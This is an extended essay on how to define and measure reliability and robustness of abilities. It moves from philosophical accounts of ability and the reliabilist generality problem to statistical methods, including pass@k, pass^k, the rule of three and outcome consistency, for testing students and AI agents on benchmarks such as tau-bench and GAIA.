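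Some accounts of ability, such as Mark Brown's, require success in every one of a set of situations. Philosophers have objected that able people sometimes fail. Kikkert replies first that someone who *generally* has the option of doing something can fail on a given day, so at least one sense of ability allows for failure. Second, where she does require success in every situation, she means only the very nearest situations, which is a weaker requirement than Brown's.

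*Ability, control, and chance*, a blog post from 2021, defends the more radical view that ability, in one ordinary sense of the word, requires neither control nor wide availability. Usain Bolt was able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he managed it only in very specific conditions and had little control over his exact time. Its author is also inclined to say that a lift can carry 5,000 kg even if it can do so only when the air is between 0 and 1 °C, since one could cool the air. On this view, we assume that the lift will carry the load on an ordinary day because of what people usually bother to mention, not because of what "can" means.

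Kikkert can agree about Bolt, since having an option requires neither dimension. The lift example gives testers a good reason to ask for more than having an option, because a building manager who reads "5,000 kg" on a notice wants to know what the lift will carry in July.

The post also describes a stronger sense of "can" that requires control, and it explains this control as knowledge. This explanation works well for Lizzie, who could press the winning button but doesn't know which one it is. It is less convincing for the learner driver, who may know exactly what to do with the clutch on a hill and still succeed only occasionally.

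### Artemis and the bewitched targets

Some philosophers think we can tell whether a success is an exercise of ability without looking at other situations. Ernest Sosa and Fernando Broncano-Berrocal hold that it is if it *manifests* the ability, as salt manifests its solubility when it dissolves. John Greco holds that the ability must *explain* the success. If one gust of wind blows a good archer's arrow off course and another blows it back, her hit doesn't manifest her skill. We can see that from what the wind did, without asking what would have happened otherwise.

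People who take this position usually support it with a case like one that Kikkert adapts from Duncan Pritchard. Artemis hits a target at archery practice. She doesn't know that Apollo has surrounded every other target on the range with a force field that stops arrows. She could easily have picked another target and failed. Yet she surely hit this one through skill, so it seems that people can exercise an ability even when their success is not secure.

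Kikkert answers that this depends on which situations count as near. If the near situations are those most like the actual one overall, they include some in which Artemis aims at a bewitched target. Following Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese, Kikkert instead counts the situations that are at least as normal as the actual one for the task in question. We already judge athletic ability this way. As Greco points out, a batter who can hit fastballs doesn't lose that ability because he couldn't hit them in the dark or with sand in his eyes. The standard also adjusts to unusual tasks. If Jane swims a mile in very cold water, it doesn't matter whether she would have managed it if there had also been enormous waves.

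On this view, whether Artemis exercised an ability depends on which ability is meant. She exercised her ability to hit targets, because the relevant situations are those in which she aims at ordinary targets, and she is a superb archer. But she did not exercise an ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings, because she would have missed in equally normal situations of that sort.

So the case doesn't refute Kikkert, but her account now relies heavily on the idea of normal conditions. If we could call anything that makes an archer miss abnormal, every hit would count as controlled. Her rule prevents some of this by requiring us to include any situation at least as normal as the archer's own. A tester can prevent more of it by listing the normal conditions before anyone shoots.

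Her opponents also have a point that the Artemis case doesn't show. Suppose a driving instructor uses dual controls to do all the steering when his pupil practises parking. The car would end up neatly in the space in all the nearest situations, but the ability would be the instructor's. Kikkert could fairly say that the pupil didn't park the car. To know that, however, we have to find out how the car got into the space, and if the instructor steers every time, we can't find out just by repeating the exercise.

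### Exercising an ability without succeeding

Kikkert and her opponents discuss successes, but J. Adam Carter argues that people can exercise an ability without succeeding at the thing it is an ability to do. In his example, Paul must show that he can clear a ten-foot bar to join his school's pole-vaulting team. A dishonest rival tells him that the bar will be at thirteen feet, so Paul sets it there and clears it. It would be pointless for the coach to then ask for a jump at ten feet. Carter concludes that Paul has exercised his ability to clear a ten-foot bar, although he has not cleared one.

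Carter also appeals to training. Athletes often improve by practising in conditions so hard that they keep failing. If people exercised an ability only when they succeeded, most of that practice wouldn't exercise the ability it was meant to improve.

To test such cases, Carter holds Paul's skill and physical state as they were during the jump and considers nearby situations in which the bar is at ten feet and Paul tries to clear it. If Paul would succeed in enough of them, his thirteen-foot jump was an exercise of the ten-foot ability. Since Carter asks only for "enough" situations, his test is more lenient than Kikkert's. It is also lenient in that someone who raises an eyebrow at the television news may count as exercising an ability to annoy his father, who isn't in the room. Carter accepts this and says that it sounds odd only because there is usually no reason to mention it.

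It seems more natural to call Paul's jump excellent *evidence* that he can clear ten feet. The coach would make the same decision on either description. Even evidence this good could mislead, as in Carter's example of a vaulter with a blind spot that hides a bar at ten feet but not at thirteen.

### When the act changes

Kikkert's dimensions, local control and global availability, both keep the act the same and vary the circumstances, slightly for local control and widely for global availability. They don't cover how success at one act bears on success at a different one, such as clearing ten feet and clearing thirteen feet. Robustness across task types requires the act itself to vary, for example from adding to subtracting.

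If we describe the act more broadly, as solving an arithmetic problem, to include subtraction, a student who can only add would still pass, because the broader act is easier to do. Kikkert notes that parking in some particular circumstances can't be more widely available to a driver than parking, because anyone who parks in those circumstances parks. Similarly, solving an arithmetic problem is at least as widely available as adding, because anyone who adds solves an arithmetic problem.

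The description works if it lets the tester choose the problem. "Solving whichever arithmetic problem the tester sets" is a single act, and the problem becomes one of the circumstances. If the tester sets 82 − 45, a student who adds the numbers fails. A student who has this act available for all four operations, with control over each, has shown robustness as well as reliability. This closes the gap because the original claim was about arithmetic, which everyone agrees includes the four operations.

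Describing unrelated tasks as a single act doesn't help. "Doing whatever the tester asks" is also a single act, and someone who can add and juggle can do it in two sorts of circumstance, but her juggling is no evidence that she understands arithmetic. Ryle's marksman is a harder case, since we could describe both his shooting and his advice to the man beside him as allowing for the wind. That description assumes that he uses the same ability for both. A tester would want to find out whether he does, and measuring his control and the availability of each act won't show this.

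Narrower descriptions cause a similar problem. When the learner driver fails to park on a hill, we can say that parking is not very widely available to her, or that parking on a hill is a separate act she hasn't learned. Kikkert's framework allows both descriptions. Under the first, she is unreliable at a task she has begun to master; under the second, she is reliable at one task and can't yet do another.

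## Deciding where one task type ends

Every test raises the choice between "she is unreliable at parking" and "she hasn't learned to park on hills". Suppose a student who can do 23 + 34 then does 823 + 134. Her teacher may say she has succeeded at a new type of task, three-digit sums, and has shown some robustness. A colleague may say three-digit sums are just more addition, so she has only shown reliability. We can redescribe any success on a new task type as reliability, because a wider type always includes both the old problems and the new one.

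We can redescribe failures too. Most teachers would treat 23 + 34 and 47 + 18 as the same type of task, but only the second requires carrying a one from the units to the tens. A student who never carries will still be right whenever the final digits add up to nine or less, which happens for 55% of pairs of two-digit numbers. We can describe her as unreliable at adding two-digit numbers, or as perfectly reliable at sums without carrying and unable to do the others.

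### One set of results, three verdicts

Suppose a student attempts 100 additions of each of four kinds, and the pass mark is 90%. She gets 98% of two-digit sums right, 90% of three-digit sums, 60% of word problems and 20% of sums in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" stands for nine. The two-digit and three-digit sums are written in numerals, in ordinary base ten.

| How the tester divides the problems | Success rates | Verdict |
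|---|---|---|
| One type: addition | 67% | Not reliable at addition |
| Two types: base-ten sums in figures; everything else | 94% and 40% | Reliable at one type, not at the other |
| Four types | 98%, 90%, 60% and 20% | Reliable at two types, not at the other two |

Marking more problems won't show which row is right, because all three rows summarise the same 400 answers. The 67% figure also depends on the mix of problems. If the test had contained 700 two-digit sums and 100 problems of each other kind, the same student would have scored about 86% with the same success rate on each kind.

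Robustness depends on the division as much as reliability does. If all addition is one type, this test can't measure robustness, because there is no second type. If every problem is its own type, reliability means only getting the same problem right again, and nearly everything else she does counts as robustness.

### The generality problem

Philosophers of knowledge have debated a similar problem for decades. According to *reliabilism*, a theory of justification that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that usually produces true beliefs. A single episode of thinking produces only one belief, so only a type of process can have a success rate, but every episode belongs to many types.

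Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, give the example of Jones, who comes to believe from the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. If the relevant type of process is reading the local newspaper, his belief probably comes from a reliable process. If it is reading in general, the process probably isn't reliable enough for knowledge. The *generality problem* is to say which type determines whether Jones's belief is justified.

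Richard Feldman pointed out in 1985 that a solution must avoid two extremes. If process types are so narrow that each has a single instance, a type is perfectly reliable when the one belief it produces is true and perfectly unreliable when that belief is false. If types are very broad, beliefs of very different quality come out as equally justified. For example, if all inference is one type, a belief reached by careful proof is no more justified than one reached by hasty generalisation. Feldman and Earl Conee added in 1998 that a solution must be principled, must sort beliefs sensibly, and must not bring in ideas foreign to reliabilism. They found that no existing proposal met all these conditions and called the prospects "worse than bleak".

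Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, had already replied that psychological facts determine the type of a belief-forming process. On his view, such a process is the operation of a function, a settled way of going from certain features of what someone perceives or already believes to a new belief. A man who looks out of the window and believes that he sees a maple may be relying on the shape of the leaves, the colour or the bark. Whatever he actually relies on determines the type. The day of the week doesn't affect the type, because it plays no part in producing the belief.

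We can often find out which function is at work by varying the problem. Suppose Sam knows that John will come to the party if he is well, and that John is well. Sam may conclude that John will come because he has grasped the logic of the argument, or because he would draw that conclusion from any beliefs about John. Alston suggests giving Sam other arguments, some with the same logical form and some without. Alston admits that his solution works only if there is usually a fact about which function a person used. If there isn't, he thinks reliabilism is hopeless. Conee and Feldman objected that his types are much narrower than reliabilists are supposed to need.

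The proposal can be very useful to a tester. In base nine, 47 + 18 makes 66, not 65, because we carry at nine. A student who adds as usual will still be right when neither column adds up to nine or more, which happens in about 24% of two-digit sums in base nine. The student in the table scored 20%, so she may be doing ordinary addition throughout, with no partial grasp of base nine. If so, she is treating the base-nine sums as the same task as the others, although she was supposed to do a different one.

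James Beebe proposed in 2004 that we find the type by looking at success rates. He first limits the candidates to types whose members all solve the same information-processing problem, by the same method, using the same basic mental equipment. Among these, the relevant type is the broadest *homogeneous* one that includes the episode. A type T is homogeneous if there is no further feature F that changes its success rate, that is, no F for which

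P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T).

The task type "recognising trees" has to specify the light, because good light affects whether people recognise trees correctly. The type leaves out the day of the week, which has no effect.

Dutant and Olsson prove that this proposal fails. If a type produces some true beliefs and some false ones, the members that produced true beliefs have a success rate of 100%. That differs from the rate for the whole type, so the type isn't homogeneous. A homogeneous type must therefore have a success rate of either 100% or 0%. A true belief formed by wishful thinking then either has no relevant type or comes from a perfectly reliable process. So Beebe's proposal either gives no answer or is trivial, because "reliable" comes to mean "true". A teacher who followed it would divide the word problems into the 60 that the student got right and the 40 that she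 got wrong, and conclude that the student was perfectly reliable at the 60.

Ignoring small differences in success rate doesn't help. If we divide a type into its successes and its failures, at least one group's success rate will differ from the average by 50 percentage points or more. A better solution comes from Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability Beebe had used. Salmon allowed only divisions that we can make without referring to the outcome. To find how often we will draw a red ball from an urn, we may consider every third draw separately, but not every draw of a red ball.

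This blocks the proof, but Dutant and Olsson think a deeper problem remains. Suppose Smith calls any tree with fairly large leaves a maple. He will be right far more often when there are maples nearby, and we can check this condition without asking whether his belief is true. The relevant type would then be Smith's method as used near maples, which may well be reliable even though Smith is bad at recognising maples.

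They also show that there may be no unique answer. To adapt their example, suppose another student gets every sum right except three-digit sums set in words. Her success on 23 + 34 belongs to both "sums in figures" and "two-digit sums". She has a perfect record on each, neither type includes the other, and addition as a whole is not homogeneous. We could combine the two into "sums that are in figures or have two digits", but if we allow that, we could also combine everything a student happens to get right into one type.

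A reliabilist needs an answer that doesn't depend on who is asking, because Jones's belief is either justified or not. Testers have an easier problem, since they usually have a reason for testing and can use it to decide where one task type ends.

### Criteria for sameness of type

The simplest way to sort problems is by how they look. This separates sums written in numerals from word problems, and anyone can apply it. But 47 + 18 looks the same in base nine and base ten, even though the answers differ.

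We could instead sort problems by the procedure they require. This puts base-nine sums in a separate type and explains why a student who can't carry fails some sums and not others. However, many problems don't require any particular procedure. One student may do 99 + 47 in columns, while another adds 100 to 47 and takes away 1. A tester who uses this sum to test carrying will give the second student credit for carrying when she didn't do it.

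Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that practice at one task improves performance at another only to the extent that the tasks share elements. When people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, for example, the improvement carried over only partly to other shapes and sizes. This suggests counting two tasks as one type if they share enough elements, but success at one may still not carry over to the other. Driving in France shares nearly every element with driving in Britain, yet a British driver's habits will put her on the wrong side of the road. We would also have to decide what counts as one element. Carrying from the units and carrying from the tens could be one element or two, and deciding which is the same kind of problem as deciding whether two tasks are one type.

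Another approach is to ask how far a problem is from what the person has practised. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci distinguished nine dimensions of transfer. Three concern the content: what sort of skill the person learned, what sort of improvement the researcher measures, and how much the person has to remember unaided. The other six concern the context: the subject area, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting, and the medium, such as speech or writing.

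Someone who learned to add at a school desk will probably manage to total prices aloud in a market ten years later, although the two settings differ greatly on most of the context dimensions. Base-nine sums on the same sheet as ordinary sums are close to them on all six dimensions, yet the student in the table gets four out of five wrong. Barnett and Ceci could reply that the difference is in content, because base nine requires the principle behind carrying and she learned only a routine. That seems right, but it explains her errors by the procedure she learned rather than by distance in context. Distance is also hard to measure for language models because their developers rarely publish the training data, as Grzankowski and colleagues note.

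The last criterion is the purpose of the judgement. A shop that adds up prices has no use for base nine. If its work is evenly split between two-digit and three-digit sums and all mistakes matter equally, it can treat both as one type with a success rate of 94%. But that grouping gives the manager no reason to expect 94% when the same student adds up timesheets, where minutes carry at sixty. For example, 2 hours 47 minutes plus 1 hour 18 minutes is 4 hours 5 minutes, and a student who always carries at ten will often get such sums wrong.

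The procedure usually best predicts which problems a student will get wrong next, and the purpose determines which of those mistakes matter. A tester needs both, but they can conflict.

### Harlow's monkeys

The psychologist Harry Harlow published experiments in 1949 that are hard to classify by any of these criteria. In each problem, a monkey chose between two objects and got a reward for picking the correct one. The same pair came up for several trials before a new pair replaced it. The monkey could only guess on the first trial, but the result showed which object was correct, so it could be right on every later trial with that pair.

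Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 of these problems. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that on the first eight problems they chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. On the last 112 they did so more than 90% of the time. They can't have improved by learning to prefer a feature the correct objects shared, since a feature that went with the reward in one pair might not in the next.

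If each pair is a separate task, the monkeys had become good at learning new tasks, and the 90% is evidence of robustness. But we can also describe the task as staying with an object that brought a reward and switching away from one that didn't. Every pair is then another instance of a single task, and the 90% measures reliability. Harlow's description partly fits both views. He thought his monkeys had acquired a "generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem", not hundreds of separate habits.

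The best description seems to change during the experiment. At first the monkeys improved slowly on each pair, as we would expect if each was a separate task for them. By the end, one trial was usually enough to learn a new pair. The experimenter set the same sort of problem throughout, so the change was in how the monkeys dealt with it.

Later experiments suggest that the boundary also depends on the species and the training. According to Medin, chimpanzees practised with only one pair of objects while the experimenter repeatedly switched which one was correct, and they then dealt efficiently with new pairs straight away. In another experiment, monkeys that completed 2,000 trials with six pairs did about as well on new pairs as monkeys without that training.

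A small study from 1960 comes closest to testing where the boundary lies. Three monkeys solved 168 problems in which the objects differed in colour, then moved on to problems in which they differed in shape. They started at chance on the second trial of the shape problems, though they should have done well from the beginning if "stay or switch" had become a single task for them. But they improved faster than they had with colours, which suggests that the shape problems were not entirely new to them.

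Psychologists disagree about which procedure the monkeys used, so we can't use it to settle the matter either. Medin doubts that they followed an abstract rule such as "stay or switch". He thinks they may have learned to expect rewards and then generalised from one problem to the next, which is a simpler explanation.

### How finely to define a capacity

Besides dividing up the tasks, we have to decide how closely something must resemble the human version of a capacity to count as having it. Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, raises this question about theories of consciousness. Animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly the same mental architecture as people, so most of these theories are hard to apply to them. If a theory requires an exact match, only humans will qualify, so a theory meant to cover other cases must specify how close the match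 has to be. Shevlin recommends relying on theory only modestly in such cases. De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, defends relying more heavily on theory against this criticism.

Grzankowski and colleagues apply the *specificity problem* to tests of language models. Before we can treat a model's failure as evidence that it lacks a capacity, we have to decide which departures from human performance matter. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when they find evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of belief, a system that never feels it may have no beliefs. But if belief only requires making simple assertions, or choosing what to do according to the context, even a chess computer may have some. The decision is easy in extreme cases, but harder for the many models that make mistakes people wouldn't make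 on some tasks and do better than people on others.

A tester can rule out some definitions of a task type by checking whether they exclude people who clearly have the capacity or include someone who clearly lacks it. For example, if the ability to add included adding in base nine, most adults who can add would not count as having it, because they have never used base nine and would do badly at first. A student who had memorised a list of sums would count if the ability required only right answers to familiar ones.

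That check doesn't mean a model has to use a human method. A machine that converts every number to binary before adding it is still adding. Grzankowski and colleagues cite a warning against assuming that a model's solution can't be general just because a person would have solved the problem differently.

### Whether there is a boundary at all

The best argument for a real boundary between task types comes from cases like the student who can't carry. She scores 100% on sums without carrying and 0% on sums with it, though her overall score of 55% looks like general unreliability. It is hard to believe that this division depends only on how we choose to describe the sums.

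A way of sorting arithmetic problems into types may explain one student's mistakes but not another's. One student may go wrong when a problem requires carrying, while another carries correctly but goes wrong whenever a number contains a zero. A tester who wants to compare them needs to sort the problems the same way for both. She can't easily take that sorting from science, because different sciences classify the same thing differently. Conee and Feldman observe that recognising a face is at once an electrochemical process, a visual process and a facial-recognition process.

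Alternatively, the boundary could depend on the purpose. Mark Heller defended a similar view of the generality problem in 1995, arguing that the right level of generality varies with the context and that it is unreasonable to demand a fixed rule. Critics doubt that the context always singles out one type, but this is less of a worry for testers, who can state which types they mean. A more serious worry is that a seller's purpose may favor a misleading boundary. Someone selling a system with the results in the table would like to test it only on base-ten sums in figures and advertise a success rate of 94%.

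One can also speak of degrees of novelty instead of drawing a boundary. Chollet distinguishes several levels of *generalisation*, which he defines informally as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible move doesn't generalise at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it. An image classifier that has learned from many labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs shows local generalisation when it does so with new photographs. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation, since it would have to deal with things its makers hadn't foreseen. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought only humans, and perhaps other intelligent animals, could do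 this.

Chollet's terms differ from the ones used here. He uses "robustness" for local generalisation, which is close to reliability on new instances, and "flexibility" for broad generalisation. The noughts-and-crosses program is perfectly reliable although it doesn't generalise. Chollet also separates what is new to a system from what is new to its developers. A system may succeed at a task that is new to it because a programmer who knew the task built in the solution.

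The shape problems in the 1960 study were neither wholly new to the three monkeys nor wholly familiar, so degrees of novelty describe their case better than a sharp line does. But we still need a division between tasks. Chollet defines local generalisation as taking place within a single task or a well-defined set of tasks, and broad generalisation as covering a category of related tasks, so we can't tell which a system has shown without deciding what counts as one task. An employer who has to accept or reject a system also has to draw a line somewhere, even if the novelty of the work is a matter of degree.

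For most tests, it makes sense to set the boundary by the test's purpose and check it against the procedures the tasks require. If success rates differ sharply within a type, as they do for the student who can't carry, the tester has probably grouped two task types as one.

### Declaring the division and checking it

Before anyone attempts the problems, testers should state how they will divide them into types, how many of each type there will be, and the pass mark. Otherwise they can too easily choose a division that suits the result. A good rule, drawn from Salmon's restriction, is that testers should be able to tell which type a problem belongs to without knowing whether anyone got it right. This rule allows "sums that require carrying" but excludes "sums that she finds difficult".

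After the test, testers should score the same answers under at least one other division that a knowledgeable colleague could have proposed in advance. Dutant and Olsson mention in a footnote that a reliabilist doesn't strictly need a unique type for each belief. A group of types that were all reliable or all unreliable would be enough, because the verdict would be the same whichever we chose. Testers can look for the same kind of agreement. Where there is none, they can report the success rate for each type, much as Mark Wunderlich has suggested judging a belief by a list of reliabilities instead of one.

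Suppose the student's tester had defined two types, base-ten sums in figures and everything else, with a pass mark of 90% on each. The student scores 94% on the first and 40% on the second, so she passes only the first. A colleague suggests dividing the problems by base instead. She then averages about 83% on the three kinds of base-ten problem, including the word problems, and 20% on base nine, so she fails both types.

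She doesn't reach 90% across the kinds of addition tested on either division, so that conclusion is fairly safe. The conclusion that she is reliable at one of the two types holds only on the first division. The tester should say that the student is reliable at base-ten sums *in figures*, and add that her rate drops below the pass mark when word problems are included. If the pass mark were 95%, even the claim about sums in figures would depend on the division, since her 94% would fail but her 98% on two-digit sums alone would pass.

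## Measuring success within one task type

To measure how reliably a student adds two-digit numbers, a tester decides what counts as a right answer, draws a sample of sums, gives the student each one several times, and calculates a success rate with a margin of error. A mistake at any of these steps can make the success rate a poor measure of the student's reliability, even if it looks precise.

### What counts as success

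Even when a student gets a sum right, the tester has to decide whether it counts as a success if she took ten minutes or first wrote a wrong answer and crossed it out. Longer tasks need more of these decisions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They would count a right result as a failure if the AI system broke a rule to get it, and they would count it as a success if a system recognised that it couldn't justify an answer and passed the problem to a person. Counting such referrals as successes is sensible in a hospital, but if every referral counted, a system that referred every problem would have a perfect record. It is safer to count right answers, wrong answers and referrals separately.

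*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) automatically marks AI agents on complicated customer service tasks. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle, and the agent has to talk to the customer, follow the shop's policy and update its database. The researchers wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct. A program compares that state with the actual one and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. But an agent can pass by making the right return without first asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their program misses such failures.

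The answer key can also be wrong. According to Rabanser and colleagues, other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, the models' accuracy rose significantly.

### New instances and repeats

The tester should draw the sums at random from all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, or from the sums that come up in the work the student will do. If she makes them up, she may choose too many that don't require carrying.

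The tester also has to decide whether to set more sums or to set the same sums more often. Suppose two students, Nadia and Tom, each get half their answers right. Nadia always solves the same half of the sums and fails the other half, while Tom has an even chance of getting any sum right each time he tries it. If the tester sets 100 different sums once each, both students will score about 50 and she can't tell them apart. If she sets 20 sums five times each, Nadia will get every sum right either five times or not at all, while Tom will get most of them right two or three times.

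Nadia's teacher can find out what her failed sums have in common, and someone else can do those sums in the meantime. Neither is possible for Tom, because there is no fixed group of sums that he fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards institute, makes the same point about AI agents. Two agents can be equally accurate even if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks each time, but developers can target a fix only at the first.

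Repeats have a price, however. Let *m* be the number of sums and *r* the number of times the tester sets each one. The standard error of the success rate, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is

√( *V*/*m* + *W*/(*mr*) ).

*V* is the variance in the student's chance of success from one sum to another. *W* is the average variance between her attempts at the same sum. The draft guidance names both sources of variation, the choice of test items (*V*) and the randomness in a model's replies to each item (*W*).

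For Tom, *V* is 0 and *W* is 0.25, so 100 answers give a standard error of 5 percentage points however the tester divides them between different sums and repeats. For Nadia, *V* is 0.25 and *W* is 0, so 100 different sums also give a standard error of 5 points, but ten sums asked ten times each give about 16, because repeating a sum adds no information about her overall rate. The best plan for most tests is therefore to use many instances and repeat each a few times.

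A range of two standard errors on either side of the estimate covers the true rate about 95% of the time. If Tom gets 50 sums out of 100 right, his true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If another student gets 95 right out of 100 different sums, an exact calculation gives a range of about 89% to 98%, so the tester can't yet be confident that her true rate is at least 95%.

### When there are no failures

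The standard error is useless after a perfect score. If a student gets ten sums out of ten right, the estimated standard error is zero, even though ten sums can't prove that she never makes mistakes.

We can instead ask how high her failure rate could be without making a perfect score surprising. If she fails each sum with probability *p*, and the sums are independent, her chance of getting *n* of them right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate we can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would make this chance 5%:

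(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. After 100 sums without a mistake, the student's failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

A tester needs about 300 sums without a mistake to support the claim that a student can add at the market stall with at least 99% success. If the student makes one mistake, the tester needs about 475 sums in all. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about their research, suggest that AI agents working on their own in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999% before their unpredictability stops mattering. Showing this would take between 3,000 and 300,000 independent trials without a failure. τ-bench has 165 tasks, so an agent with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of nearly 2%.

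The trials also have to be independent, and repeats often aren't. If a student is like Nadia, whose result on a given sum never changes, setting her 30 sums ten times each gives only 30 independent trials, not 300, and her failure rate could be as high as 10%.

The result also applies only to the system and conditions that the tester sampled. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of an AI system whenever its model, prompt or tools change, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

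### Many steps in a row

A 1% failure rate per step can make a task with many steps fail most of the time. If a shopkeeper does 100 additions to total a bill and gets each right 99% of the time, independently of the others, her chance of getting the whole bill right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To get the whole bill right 99% of the time, she would need to get each addition right about 99.99% of the time.

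That calculation, like the one for the translator's 200 sentences, relies heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose the shopkeeper makes mistakes only on the one day in a hundred when she is ill, and on that day she gets every addition wrong. She still gets 99% of additions right, but she also gets 99% of bills right. At the other extreme, suppose every bill contains exactly one mistake, which is equally likely to fall on any of the 100 additions. She again gets 99% of additions right, but she never gets a bill right. A 99% success rate on additions is therefore compatible with any success rate on bills from 0% to 99%.

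Mistakes can also affect later steps. A shopkeeper who notices that a total looks too high may go back and correct it, so the final bill is still right. An AI agent that misreads a customer's order number may carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong order.

Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying success rates without evidence that the successes are independent. They cite experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together. This is a particular problem when one agent checks another's work. If each misses 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second agent catches nothing the first missed. When the whole task is short enough to repeat, measuring success on whole bills is better than calculating it from single additions.

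### At least one success, or all of them

Researchers who test language models use two measures of success over repeated tries. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries at an instance succeeds, and *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. They average each measure over all the instances. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run several versions of a program and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where each customer needs the right result and nobody will pick the best of several attempts.

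The two measures separate Nadia from Tom, although their success rates on a single try are the same.

| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | 50% | about 94% |
| Four successes in four (pass^4) | 50% | about 6% |

To estimate these figures, the tester makes *n* tries at an instance, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The estimates for that instance are

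pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose a system succeeds in 8 tries out of 10 and *k* is 4. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten tries. In 70 of them all four are successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or about 0.33. Only two tries failed, so every group of four includes at least one success and the estimate of pass@4 is 1. But if the system's true success rate is 80%, it will still fail all four tries in about one of every 600 sets of four.

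The simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, instead of 0.33. This method overestimates pass^4 on average, because an observed rate that is too high by chance raises the result more than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it. Counting groups of four avoids this bias because each group is a fair sample of four tries.

In 2024, OpenAI's now-outdated GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had been like Nadia, always solving the same tasks, its pass^8 would also have been 61%. If it had been like Tom, with a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was in between, solving some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

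When τ-bench repeats a task, the simulated customer may phrase the same request differently. An agent can fail on a second try because of its own randomness or because the customer said something that confused it. This is realistic, but it means pass^k on this test partly reflects how well the agent handles rewording.

More recent tests still use pass^k. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts such tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the success rate on one try. Nadia would score 1 and Tom 0.25. But a student with a 95% chance on every sum would score about 0.90, even though she makes mistakes at random like Tom. The ratio therefore partly measures skill at adding as well as consistency.

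### Consistency in recent AI agents

In a larger study of repeated runs, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 error-free airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that requires agents to search the web, handle files and reason in several steps. Where they could, the researchers turned off random word choice, so the remaining differences between runs came from other sources, such as tiny rounding differences in the hardware. They also tried five paraphrases of each task, changed the format of data, and made software tools fail 20% of the time.

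Their measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time is *outcome consistency*. If *p* is the agent's observed success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, and so do five failures. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. With only five runs, though, an agent that succeeds purely at random half the time will score about 0.2 on average, not 0, because it will sometimes get four or five results the same by luck.

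Outcome consistency was low across all the models. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. The blog post reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% for an earlier set of 14 models. That range may not be reliable, because the published paper acknowledges a mistake in the calculation given in an earlier draft.

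Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The researchers suggest that it is easier to behave consistently in a closed system with a fixed set of tools than on the open web. Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but several did much worse on GAIA when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

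Rabanser and colleagues claim that none of their four dimensions of reliability depends on how capable a system is. On their view, a very capable system may be unreliable, and a weaker one may be reliable at the tasks it can do. Nadia and Tom are equally accurate but at opposite ends of the consistency scale, which shows that this independence is possible for consistency.

But high accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be between runs, just as it does between paraphrases. For any set of results with an overall accuracy of *a*, outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, where consistency can take any value, 0.81 at 95%, and 0.96 at 99%. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate model would have to be consistent, and reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That is a good reply for difficult tests like GAIA, but on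 easier tasks accuracy and consistency stop being independent well before a model is perfect.

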